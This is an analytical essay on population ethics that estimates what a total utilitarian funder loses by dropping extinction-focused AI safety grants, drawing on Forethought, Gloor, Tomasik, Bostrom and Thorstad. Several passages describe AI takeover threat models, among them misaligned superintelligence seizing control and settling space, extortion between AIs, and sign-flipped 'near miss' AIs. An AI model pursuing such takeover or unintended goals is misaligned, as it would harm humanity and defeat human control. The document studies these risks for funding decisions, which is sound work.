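# What a total utilitarian longtermist loses by dropping extinction-risk reduction from AI safety work

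## What is being dropped and how the loss is measured

A philanthropic funder has a fixed budget for AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. She is a total utilitarian, meaning she ranks outcomes by the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. If things go well, most of those people will live in the far future, so she spends a good part of her money on projects that lower the chance of AI causing human extinction. Her advisers object that on some serious moral views, preventing extinction does no good beyond sparing the people now alive, and on others it may do harm. They ask her to keep the whole budget in AI safety but drop whatever those views dispute. Nobody seems to have published an answer to how much she would lose, by her own standard, if she agreed.

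### The moral views

Population ethics is the study of choices that affect who will live and how many. Philosophers in the field call the funder's position the total view, or totalism. In the survey *Population axiology*, Greaves defines it as the view that one outcome is better than another exactly when its total wellbeing is higher, and writes an outcome's value as the number of people multiplied by their average wellbeing. For example, two hundred people at level 5 are exactly as good as a hundred people at level 10 (Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill, *Population Ethics*, 2023). Philosophers generally set zero at the point where a life becomes worth living. On the total view, adding a life above zero makes the world better, and adding one below zero makes it worse.

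Longtermism is the separate claim that the effects of our choices on the far future matter most, or nearly so, in deciding what to do. Some writers, including Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) in *Essays on Longtermism*, use the word for the weaker claim that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The funder holds the stronger claim. The total view alone does not imply it, because the far future might be beyond anyone's influence. And many longtermists do not hold the total view.

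A simple example shows how the total utilitarian differs from her rivals. One couple could have a child who would be happy all her life, and another could have a child whose life would be almost nothing but pain. A surgeon can save a thirty-year-old woman who has happy decades ahead of her. None of these choices affects anyone else.

| | Adding the happy life | Adding the miserable life | Saving the existing person |
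|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Good | Bad | Good |
| Person-affecting view (with the asymmetry explained below) | Neither good nor bad | Bad | Good |
| Suffering-focused view | Of little or no value | Bad, and the most important to prevent | Usually good; on the strictest versions, only so far as it reduces suffering |

A totalist values extra wellbeing equally whether it goes to an existing person or a new one. Chappell and colleagues point out that, on this view, creating a person at wellbeing level 100 is slightly better than raising an existing person from level 1 to level 100.

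On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone, and a child who is never born misses nothing. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for this is "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Strict neutrality would also apply to creating miserable people, which few people can accept, so many defenders adopt the procreative asymmetry, on which it is bad to create people with negative wellbeing but not good to create people with positive wellbeing. This idea has proved hard to turn into a consistent theory. Suppose that adding a happy person leaves the world exactly as good as before. Then adding her at level 5 must be exactly as good as adding her at level 100, which is plainly false. Greaves credits this argument to John Broome and shows that more elaborate versions of the theory have their own problems.

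A suffering-focused view gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* supports this priority with a choice between flying to one planet to help its unhappy beings and flying to another to create a thousand times as many happy ones. Many people would help the unhappy beings. Suffering-focused views include negative utilitarianism, on which only suffering counts, as well as less strict views. According to the *Suffering-Focused Ethics (SFE) FAQ*, they do not depend on the claim that most lives contain more suffering than happiness. They also differ from person-affecting views, because someone can deny that adding beings makes the world better and still care most about something other than suffering. Knutsson and Vinding give the example of someone whose highest moral priority is to preserve certain paintings.

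These judgments about single lives imply a judgment about extinction. Chappell and colleagues compare an empty world with one in which nearly everybody has an excellent life and a few people have a rare disease that makes life not worth living. On the simplest form of the asymmetry, the excellent lives add no value and the lives with the disease make the world worse, so the empty world is better. Chappell and colleagues treat this as a reason to reject the view, and most totalists would agree. But anyone who accepts the view will see the far future the same way, as many lives that add nothing and some that make things worse. The only loss they will see in extinction is the death of everyone now alive, which person-affecting views do count.

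### Extinction, existential catastrophe and AI takeover

Extinction here means the end of humanity. An existential catastrophe is the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth, AI included, or any other event that permanently destroys most of the future's potential value. An AI takeover is AI systems permanently taking control from humans, whether or not any humans survive. People who worry about AI often use the three terms interchangeably, but the differences matter for this calculation.

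Human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from a research group that studies how the arrival of advanced AI might go, gives an example of a catastrophe that humanity survives. An AI system far more capable than humans, with different goals, takes control and builds a future worth next to nothing, but it preserves Homo sapiens much as we have conserved giant pandas. A permanent worldwide totalitarian regime run by humans would also be an existential catastrophe.

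Extinction without existential catastrophe is a little harder to imagine. A pandemic might kill every human but spare other species, and Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, perhaps long enough for another species to develop intelligence and a civilisation. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) considers this more likely than not. That is a guess from the only known case of a civilisation arising, but a totalist has to take the possibility seriously because she values wellbeing regardless of who has it.

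An AI takeover that killed every human would be extinction, but the AIs would carry on a civilisation that humans began. Whether it was also an existential catastrophe would depend on what the AIs did next, particularly on whether the future they made contained much wellbeing. A total utilitarian could therefore see the takeover as a partial loss even if someone who cares about the human species saw it as a total one.

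### The screen and the loss

The advisers propose a screen that removes any intervention that is harmful or worthless on some plausible moral view. Disputed work is the AI safety work that the screen removes, and robust work is the AI safety work that it keeps.

Two respectable reasons support such a rule. First, the funder has grounds to doubt her own view. The total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion, which many people cannot accept (for any world, however good, there is a better one in which nobody has a life more than barely worth living), and Greaves describes several theorems showing that every rival theory must also give up some principle that looks compelling. Second, donors with different values do better, and trust one another more, when none of them funds work that the others consider harmful.

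The screen is still strict, because one plausible view is enough to remove a project, however much good the project does on all the others. Gentler rules would weigh the views against each other. The result also depends heavily on which views count as plausible, since each view added to the list can only reduce the set of projects that pass. But the total view is on the list, so any project that passes must be worth something to a totalist, and the funder will not lose everything.

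A portfolio is any way of dividing the whole budget among projects. The loss is the totalist value of the best unrestricted portfolio minus that of the best portfolio the screen allows. It cannot be negative, because every portfolio the screen allows was also available to the funder without it. It is zero if she would have picked robust work anyway.

The advisers are asking her to move money between projects, so her loss is the value of the work she gives up minus the value of the work the money funds instead. If the disputed projects would have done 10 units of good and the same money does 8 units in robust projects, she loses 2 units. The figure of 8 has to be the good that the extra money would do. If she already supports the best robust projects, that money goes to weaker ones, or to the same ones at a lower return, and the projects' past record will overstate the good it does.

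### Putting a value on the future

To go further she needs a scale. Forethought measures a future by how much better or worse the universe is for having had intelligent life from Earth in it. Zero is the value if that life dies out entirely, and 1 is the value of a best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of what one thinks could happen. On that scale the expected value of the future, V, is roughly a product of two numbers:

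V = S × F

S is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe this century. F is the expected value of the future if we avoid it, as a share of the best feasible future. Forethought calls the two factors Surviving and Flourishing.

The long-run future has value only if civilisation survives both this century and the centuries after it. Its expected value is therefore the chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving later centuries given that we survive this one, times F, the value of a future in which we survive both. Forethought assumes that nothing we do now changes the second factor, so it multiplies every option equally and can be dropped without changing their ranking. Forethought also assumes that F is positive. If F were negative, raising the chance of survival would make things worse, even for a totalist.

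For this purpose, Forethought counts a future as a catastrophe only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, which is much narrower than the ordinary definition. A future stuck forever at 5% of its potential has lost most of its value, but the formula counts it under F, as a survival that went badly. Futures full of misery also fall under F, because their value is far below zero. Work against s-risks, which are risks of suffering that is large relative to expected future suffering, therefore counts as a gain in F, and *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) classes it that way.

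MacAskill illustrates the formula with S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, which give V = 0.08. He describes his own views as close to these values, with a chance of survival above 80% and a future worth less than 10% of the best feasible one. In this example, removing all risk of catastrophe would raise V by 0.02, while making every surviving future a best feasible one would raise it by 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing all the risk. The ratio depends heavily on the inputs, and Forethought gives a range from 1.9 (S = 0.65, F = 0.5) to 9,801 (S = 0.99, F = 0.01). The ratio compares only the sizes of the two problems, not how much of either a grant can solve.

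The following calculation is original to this report, and its inputs are invented, with effects far larger than any one foundation could achieve. Suppose that spending the funder's whole budget on disputed work would raise S from 0.80 to 0.81, while spending it on robust work would raise F from 0.100 to 0.101. V would be 0.0800 if she did nothing, 0.0810 if she funded the disputed work, and 0.0808 if she funded the robust work. The loss from choosing the robust work is therefore 0.0002, a fifth of the 0.0010 that the disputed work would add.

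### Existential impact and trajectory impact

Many projects change both factors at once. *Beyond Existential Risk* has a formula for pulling the two effects apart, which Forethought uses to argue against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb that people pursuing the impartial good should simply maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. The value of an action x, compared with a baseline b, is

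(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

The baseline b is an action that wastes the time or money in question. P_x is the probability of no existential catastrophe if one does x, and K_x is the expected value of the future if one does x and no catastrophe happens. P_b and K_b are the same quantities under the baseline. P and K correspond to S and F above. The first half of the sum is the action's existential impact, the value it adds by changing the chance of catastrophe. The second half is its trajectory impact, the value it adds by changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens.

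Forethought's case of a strong world government shows why existential impact and trajectory impact need separate entries. In a world where terrorists have bioweapons that could kill everyone, the government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and reduce the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. With MacAskill's figures as the baseline (a combination Forethought does not make), P rises from 0.80 to 0.81 and K falls from 0.100 to 0.095. The existential impact is 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.00100, and the trajectory impact is 0.81 × −0.005, or −0.00405. The net effect is a loss of about 0.003, but someone who looked only at the risk of catastrophe would favour the government.

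The formula for existential impact sets the value of a future after catastrophe at zero. This is true by definition if all Earth-originating intelligent life has gone, but it is an assumption in the case of an AI takeover. If the AI systems went on to create something of value, preventing the takeover would gain only the difference between K and the value of that future.

The same split works for the loss. Put the best unrestricted portfolio, u, in the place of x and the best robust portfolio, r, in the place of the baseline:

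Loss = (P_u − P_r)K_r + P_u(K_u − K_r)

In the invented example, the existential part is 0.01 × 0.101, or 0.00101, and the trajectory part is 0.81 × −0.001, or −0.00081. They sum to the same 0.0002 as before. The trajectory part is negative because the robust portfolio leads to a better future than the unrestricted one, and this offsets most of the funder's loss in safety. With these inputs, the screen would cause her no loss if her robust grants raised F by about an eighth of a percentage point for every percentage point of S she gave up.

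## Which AI safety work the rival moral views dispute

To put real numbers into this formula, the funder has to know which of her grants the screen removes. It may not remove every grant aimed at AI takeover, even though a takeover could kill everyone. Lukas Gloor has written at length on what suffering-focused views recommend in practice. In an analysis last updated in 2021, he argues that on those views, preventing extinction from pandemics or nuclear war is unpromising and may be harmful, but work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) is probably good. Person-affecting views divide the work differently.

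### Why suffering-focused views doubt the value of survival

Gloor calls a view downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, following it mainly means making bad outcomes less likely. A view can qualify even if happiness has value on it. His rough test is whether reducing extreme suffering matters much more on that view than creating the best possible happiness, perhaps 100 or 1,000 times more. He thinks that at lower ratios, what to do in practice depends on the details of the view.

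His case against preventing extinction goes like this:

1. As far as anyone knows, the observable universe contains very little suffering compared with what it could contain, since sentient life may exist on only one planet.
2. Suffering on a vastly larger scale would require a civilisation that settles space.
3. If humanity survives, space settlement becomes more likely.
4. So preventing human extinction makes the largest amounts of suffering more likely, and it is bad on balance unless survival brings some benefit that outweighs this.

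To show how much scale matters, Gloor imagines that in 10% of futures life on Earth goes on as it is now, with its poverty, illness and factory farms, and that in another 10% a civilisation spreads through space and fills it with suffering. One project would turn all the Earth-bound futures into paradise, and another would cut the chance of the space-settling future by one percentage point. On a downside-focused view, the second does far more good, because a space-settling civilisation could produce far more suffering than there is on one planet.

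Gloor doubts that our descendants could go out and relieve suffering elsewhere. The universe looks empty, so there may be nobody to help, and any rescue would need compassionate people to be firmly in charge of a space-settling civilisation. He concludes that downside-focused altruists have more to lose than to gain from space settlement.

Any one project affects space settlement less than the argument suggests. Most nuclear wars and pandemics would leave survivors, and Gloor puts the chance that a large catastrophe would only delay settlement at roughly 80–93%. He infers that preventing all such catastrophes would make settlement 10–20% more likely. This seems to assume that a catastrophe would otherwise happen. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, preventing it adds only one or two percentage points to the chance of settlement.

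Preventing catastrophes also does some good on downside-focused views. A civilisation that rebuilt after a nuclear war might have worse values and more dangerous politics than ours, and Gloor thinks things would probably go worse the second time. He weighs this against the added chance of space settlement and tentatively concludes that prevention is not valuable overall. He is a little more confident that a project would be harmful if all it did was help humanity rebuild after a collapse.

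Gloor does not favour extinction. He says downside-focused altruists should not increase its risk, partly because they have reasons to cooperate with people who want humanity to continue. But even a mild objection like his is enough for the screen.

### Why AI is different

Misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, would advance technology, whereas a pandemic or nuclear war would set it back. Extra matter and energy help with almost any goal, so Gloor expects a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) to settle space whether or not it kills us first. Human extinction caused by misaligned AI would therefore not prevent the space settlement that worries people with downside-focused views. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) makes the related point that futures without humans could differ enormously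 in how much suffering they contain.

Gloor gives several reasons to expect suffering in a future that misaligned AI controls. Powerful ways of learning may involve suffering, in which case an indifferent AI might build vast numbers of worker programs that suffer. It might run simulations of evolutionary history detailed enough to contain suffering creatures. It might fight or extort rival AIs. Nobody knows whether software can suffer, but Gloor thinks even a credence of 5% or lower that it can would matter a great deal at this scale.

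An AI that cared about suffering would accept some inefficiency to avoid causing it. It might use coarser simulations, for instance, or design its workers to be happy most of the time. So alignment work changes what kind of civilisation settles space, whereas preventing a pandemic mainly changes whether one does. Sotala and Gloor's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues on similar grounds that superintelligence could cause s-risks or help to prevent them, and that people with many different values have reason to want them prevented.

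This exception depends on the prediction that misaligned AI would settle space. If it killed everyone but then stayed on Earth or stopped working, a downside-focused view would give no more reason to prevent the takeover than to prevent a deadly pandemic. Gloor thinks misaligned AI would probably settle space but allows that it might not always do so. The prediction doesn't settle how much a totalist would value the AI's civilisation.

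He judges alignment work "probably positive" overall, with high variance. On downside-focused views, he expects it to be "roughly neutral or slightly positive" when researchers pay little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive when they take great care to avoid them. This is a problem for the funder, because ordinary alignment research may have too little value on these views to pass the screen.

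### Near misses

Gloor's main reason for doubt is that partial success could be worse than failure. In a near miss, an AI comes close to sharing human values but gets something wrong, and the results are worse than if nobody had tried to give it those values.

Brian Tomasik, in an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, gives an extreme example called SignFlip. Engineers give an AI a perfect description of human values and program it to maximize them, but an error puts a minus sign in front of the goal. The AI then fills the galaxies it can reach with whatever humans most want to avoid. The outcome is worse the more accurately the engineers described human values, whereas an AI built only to make paperclips would not aim at torment.

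Tomasik calls this a toy example, and engineers could guard against it with error-correcting memory and independent checks. But people make similar mistakes. In 2016, an aide on Hillary Clinton's campaign meant to warn colleagues that an email to its chairman was illegitimate, but typed "legitimate". Gibberish would have done no harm, but after this reply hackers got into the chairman's account.

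His other example, MisconfiguredMinds, is slightly more realistic. People ask an AI to create as many happy beings as possible, but it misunderstands what makes a mind happy and fills space with beings who have severe depression or anxiety. Tomasik expects much less suffering per mind than in SignFlip, because the AI is not trying to cause any, but the total could still be vast.

Near misses are a bigger problem for a downside-focused view than for totalism. Tomasik supposes that the future will, by default, contain a millionth of the maximum possible suffering. An AI that shared our concern for suffering could at best prevent that millionth, but if a sign flip made it maximize suffering instead, it would create the full amount. On these numbers, giving an AI that concern does more harm than good if the chance of a sign flip is above about one in a million. A totalist fears the sign flip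 just as much, but she also values the enormous amount of happiness that successful alignment could create, which makes the gamble far more attractive to her. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and does not conclude from it that giving an AI concern for suffering does harm overall.

Whether more alignment research raises or lowers the risk of a near miss depends on how much people have already done. The risk would be about zero with no alignment research, because AI would not be aimed at human values at all, and zero with perfect research, so it peaks somewhere in between. An extra grant therefore increases the risk if we are short of the peak and reduces it if we are past it, and nobody knows which side we are on.

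But this curve covers only near misses, and a badly misaligned AI could cause terrible suffering too. Tomasik is unsure which kind of AI is worse. A near-miss AI that had absorbed most of human morality might avoid creating the worst agonies, such as being eaten alive, while a paperclip maximiser would simulate them whenever that was useful. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand sentience so badly that it created very little of it. But outcomes like SignFlip could be so terrible that, even at a low probability, they make near misses worse in expectation.

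Gloor describes failures that could happen without a technical error. People might fix an AI's definition of suffering too early and leave out insect-like digital minds that they would later have come to care about. They might give every person, including a few sadists, an astronomical share of resources to use as they please. Rivals might also threaten a well-aligned AI with whatever humans find most horrible unless it gives way. This threat would be pointless against an AI that didn't share human values. Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, go further and treat alignment with society's present values as itself a suffering risk. An AI that faithfully adopted those values could expand factory farming or create suffering in digital minds as a by-product.

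These arguments rely mainly on thought experiments, and they give a downside-focused funder more reason to choose carefully which alignment work to fund than to stop funding it. Gloor recommends systems that let people correct them or switch them off, and early systems with limited aims that do not try to capture human values in full. He uses the term "worst-case AI safety" for the search for approaches that are safest against the worst failures. Tomasik likewise thinks research on avoiding near misses has more leverage than raising or lowering the total amount of alignment research.

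### Counting the people now alive

Person-affecting views give a more familiar reason to prevent extinction, which is that it would kill everybody. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) estimates what prevention is worth for this reason alone. In April 2018, there were 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If they had all died then, they would have lost an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total.

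Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, so one in 10,000 each year. He also assumed that a billion dollars would reduce a year's risk by a hundredth of its size, a figure he borrowed from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's work on biosecurity. His model saves about 330,000 expected years of life per billion dollars, at a cost of between $1,500 and $26,000 for each year, with a mean of $9,200. (He ran it with ranges instead of single numbers, so the mean is higher than simple division would give.)

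By this estimate, preventing extinction helps people now alive less per dollar than the best global health charities do, but more than much of rich countries' marginal spending on health care. Lewis stresses that the result depends heavily on his guesses about the size of the risk and how easily money can reduce it. If the risk were ten times higher and a billion dollars still cut it by a hundredth, saving a year of life would cost about a tenth as much. One reader guessed in reply that AI alone has a 10% chance of killing everyone within fifty years, and that a billion dollars would cut this chance by a hundredth. That comes to $125 per life saved, compared with the $3,000 to $7,000 or more the reader gave for a leading malaria charity.

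In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion with the methods American agencies use to judge safety regulations. They consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They discount this at 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion.

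About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025, so the package is worth roughly $517 billion to them alone, well above its cost. AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of that cost. At the same rates, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the risk over the decade by 0.002 percentage points, or two chances in 100,000. The 0.1-point reduction for the whole package is a judgement, which Shulman and Thornley defend as a low bar but do not derive from data. But even if that figure is much too high, the AI spending could still be worthwhile to people now alive.

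Some work that protects humanity fails this test. One example is the refuges Shulman and Thornley discuss, in which a small group could survive a disaster and rebuild civilisation. Refuges would save few of the people now alive in a serious catastrophe, so almost all their value lies in future generations. They also resemble the kind of project that Gloor would count as harmful.

### Counting future misery as well

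The case so far leaves out most of the future, and few defenders of person-affecting views want to leave out all of it. Under the procreative asymmetry, miserable lives count even if they are thousands of years away. One reader of Lewis's post pointed out that anyone who accepts this, adds up harms across people and gives future ones equal weight will behave almost exactly like a negative utilitarian. Another thought that a committed believer in the asymmetry should probably want more existential risk.

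Suppose that 100 trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, and that one in a thousand of them will have a life not worth living. Survival would then lead to 100 billion miserable lives, whereas extinction now would mean about eight billion early deaths. If a moral view gives no credit for the happy lives, extinction could come out as the lesser evil. Someone can avoid this conclusion by giving the distant future less weight or by refusing to add up harms to different people, but each move needs a separate defence.

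Counting animals complicates the calculation. In the discussion of his post, Lewis noted that human extinction might leave another hundred million years of wildlife, which looks very bad on an asymmetric view if most wild animals have bad lives. He added that such estimates are so fragile that even their sign could change.

Gloor classes asymmetric person-affecting views of this kind as downside-focused, so his exception for AI should apply to them too. If a misaligned AI killed everyone and then created miserable minds, both the killing and the creation of those minds would be bad on these views. Anyone who rejects alignment work on the basis of these views therefore has to appeal to near misses, as a suffering-focused critic would.

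### The cost of delay to people now alive

Some AI safety work aims to slow AI development, which can go against the interests of people now alive. A delay would postpone any medical benefits advanced AI might bring, and people would die in the meantime. Bostrom (2026) makes this case in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence, if it went well, could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and at that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching it immediately carries a risk x of killing everyone, a launch raises life expectancy when

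(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. This threshold comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would be a third.

Bostrom also considers waiting to launch while safety improves, since the choice between launching now and never launching is artificial. In most of his cases, the best delay for people now alive is a few years or less, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. If safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study, the best plan is often to finish the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. People who discount the future, or who care less about their thousandth year of life than their fiftieth, should generally prefer a longer wait, though a large enough improvement in quality of life can reverse the effect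 of discounting.

Bostrom's model probably overstates how much people alive today would lose from a short delay. It uses a constant death rate of one person in 40 each year. By rough arithmetic, if the risk at launch is 20%, a year's delay is then worth it to people alive today only if it cuts the risk by about two percentage points. But Bostrom also reports that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or less than 1% of the world's population. At that lower rate, a cut of a little over half a percentage point would be enough.

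The objection also applies only to delay. Under Bostrom's assumptions, alignment research that reduced the risk by one percentage point without delaying the launch would add 14 years to the life expectancy of everyone alive, so a funder who accepted his whole argument would want more of such research.

Bostrom does not offer *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as policy advice, and he lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. A pause that exempted national security could move AI development into the military and make it easier for a small group to seize power, and enforcing a pause might require a dangerous apparatus of control. These would also be harms on other moral views. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says that he finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.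 In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reply that appears to be Bostrom's says that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but that it could be one part of a more plausible view, which is enough reason for the funder's advisers to raise it.

### A narrow screen and a broad one

These disagreements leave two reasonable ways to apply the rule.

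A narrow screen would drop only work whose sole benefit is human survival. It would exclude a refuge, or a project to stop terrorists from using AI to design a pathogen that could kill everyone. Gloor's argument applies whether or not a pathogen is designed with AI. The screen would keep alignment research, because it also affects how much suffering there would be in a future that AI controls.

A broad screen drops everything the narrow screen drops, plus all work to prevent AI takeover. An adviser might prefer it because she takes near misses more seriously than Gloor does, or because she doubts that misaligned AI would settle space. The broad screen still keeps worst-case safety, which tries to make failures less terrible and does not depend on making takeover less likely. The boundary would be hard to enforce in practice, because making an AI let people switch it off reduces the risk of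 both takeover and the worst near misses.

The narrow screen fits the published arguments better than the broad one. Gloor judges alignment good in expectation on downside-focused views, and Shulman and Thornley show that work against AI disasters can be good for people alive today. To justify the broad screen, the advisers would need a plausible view on which alignment is worthless or harmful on balance, not just a real possibility that it will backfire.

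The table applies both screens to the main kinds of AI safety work. The middle column covers views that count only the interests of people now alive, and the next covers both asymmetric person-affecting and suffering-focused views. "Inference" marks a judgement that follows from the view but does not come from a published source.

| Kind of work | Total view | People now alive | Suffering-focused and asymmetric views | Dropped by |
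|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Good: Shulman and Thornley | Good: Shulman and Thornley | Probably good, high variance: Gloor | Broad screen |
| Worst-case safety | Good: inference | Good: inference | Strongly good: Gloor | Neither |
| Slowing development | Can be good even if long: Bostrom | Good if short, often bad if long: Bostrom | Good if it allows more care: Gloor | Broad screen |
| Preventing AI-enabled biological attack | Good: Shulman and Thornley | Good: Shulman and Thornley | Unpromising, perhaps harmful: Gloor | Both, if the aim is to prevent extinction |
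| Preventing power concentration | Good: inference | Good: inference | Good: Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* | Neither |
| Avoiding conflict | Good: inference | Good: inference | Good: Gloor and the Center for Reducing Suffering | Neither |
| Moral status of AI | Good: inference | Little or no value: inference | Good: *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* | Neither |

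Most biological attacks would come nowhere near killing everyone, and preventing them has obvious benefits besides human survival. Leighton and Veldran list bioweapons among the ways AI misuse could cause large-scale suffering. So the narrow screen should remove only projects aimed at the rare attack that could end humanity. This is difficult because the same vaccine or early-warning system might protect against both kinds of attack.

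Slowing development passes the narrow screen because it is mainly meant to make AI safer, not only to keep humans alive. An adviser who accepted Bostrom's models could still object to a pause of several decades. Shulman and Thornley raise a similar concern when they list paying researchers not to develop risky technologies among the measures governments could take only by placing an extreme burden on people now alive. A short pause before deployment is much less controversial.

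Work on the moral status of AI concerns which systems can be harmed and how people should treat them. Someone who cared only about people now alive would see little value in protecting digital minds that do not yet exist, so the strictest reading of the rule would remove this work. But few people can accept such strict neutrality about new lives, and if the advisers do not consider it plausible, it gives them no reason to drop the work.

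## How much preventing extinction is worth on the total view

Lewis calculated that 247 billion years of life would have been lost if everyone alive in 2018 had died at once. A totalist also counts everyone who would have lived afterwards. The best-known argument that they matter far more is Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which argued that advanced technology could support a vast population of happy people in the part of the universe we can reach. Each year of delay in getting there means that an enormous number of possible people never live, but Bostrom still told utilitarians to put safety ahead of speed. If civilisation could last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point would be worth ten million years of it, so a totalist should accept almost any realistic delay in return. On the person-affecting assumptions of Bostrom's later work on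 timing, the best delay was usually a few years at most.

### Bostrom's numbers

Bostrom put figures on the argument in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. In his cautious case, humanity never leaves Earth and a billion people live here at any one time for another billion years. That makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. He then imagines cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-8:

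10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8

So a reduction in risk far too small for anyone to measure is worth a hundred million lives. Even if achieving it cost $100 billion, that would be $1,000 per life saved. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that saving a life with bed nets costs about $5,000.

Larger estimates assume that humanity spreads beyond Earth. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) explains in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that Greaves and MacAskill multiplied the number of lives a region could support per century by the number of centuries humanity might spend there. They estimated that the solar system could support 10^19 lives per century for 100 million centuries, or 10^27 in total, and that the Milky Way could support 10^36 in total. Bostrom's largest figure in the 2013 paper, 10^52 lives, assumes that people will live as software emulations of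 human brains.

Even after giving that last figure only a 1% chance of being right, Bostrom concluded that removing a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point of risk was worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, points out that on Bostrom's inputs the answer should be 10^21 times as much, which is ten billion times the published figure. The error doesn't affect the argument, since either number would far exceed the value of anything else a philanthropist could do.

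These are all estimates of capacity. They assume that people will fill the available space and stay for as long as it can support them, and a totalist must also assume that their lives will be worth living.

### If the danger never passes

Preventing extinction this century gets humanity to the next century, when something else might kill everyone, so it does not guarantee 10^16 lives. Forethought's formula leaves out the chance of surviving later centuries, which the funder needs to know to work out how much is at stake.

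The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of this, which Adamczewski and Thorstad have extended. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Each century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, that comes to only four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1%, it is almost a thousand.

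Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for the centuries after it, which add up to v/r. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv

The level of risk cancels out, because a higher risk gives us more to remove but also shortens the future of the people we save. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Eliminating it would be worth only one century. Being unsure how high the risk is doesn't change this, as long as the risk stays constant over time.

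Thorstad shows in *High risk, low reward* that, in the simple model, a high risk of extinction is no reason to value prevention more. Many people who want to prevent extinction think that it is, and that the risk is high (Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six). If we measure the cut in percentage points, high risk even makes prevention less valuable, since removing one point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 2% and 0.05v when it is 20%.

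In Bostrom's cautious case, a billion people live for a hundred years each, so v is a billion lives. At a constant risk of 20%, reducing this century's risk by 10^-8 is then worth 50 lives instead of a hundred million. Thorstad does not give the figure of 50, but it follows from his formula.

Perhaps later centuries will be worth more than this one because more people will live in them, or live better. Thorstad tries several rates of growth. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v with no growth, 0.5v if value grows in proportion to time, and 4.5v if it grows with the square of time. If value grows with the cube of time, as it might for a civilisation spreading through space in every direction, the cut is worth 60.5v. Growth adds far more when the risk is low. At 0.02% per century, the same cut is worth 75 billion v with cubic growth.

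### A time of perils

Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a dangerous period between inventing powerful technology and learning to control it. If humanity is in such a "time of perils", the estimated value of preventing extinction changes greatly.

Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later century. If humanity survives this century, it gains the century itself and an expected 9,999 more. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, which is worth 0.02 × 10,000v = 200v. The same cut was worth 0.1v under constant risk, so it is now worth 2,000 times as much because later centuries are much safer. With only one dangerous century, a higher risk now again makes a given percentage cut more valuable.

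The table shows what the cut in risk is worth if the danger lasts longer or falls by less. The one-century figures follow from Thorstad's formula, and he gives the others himself.

| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

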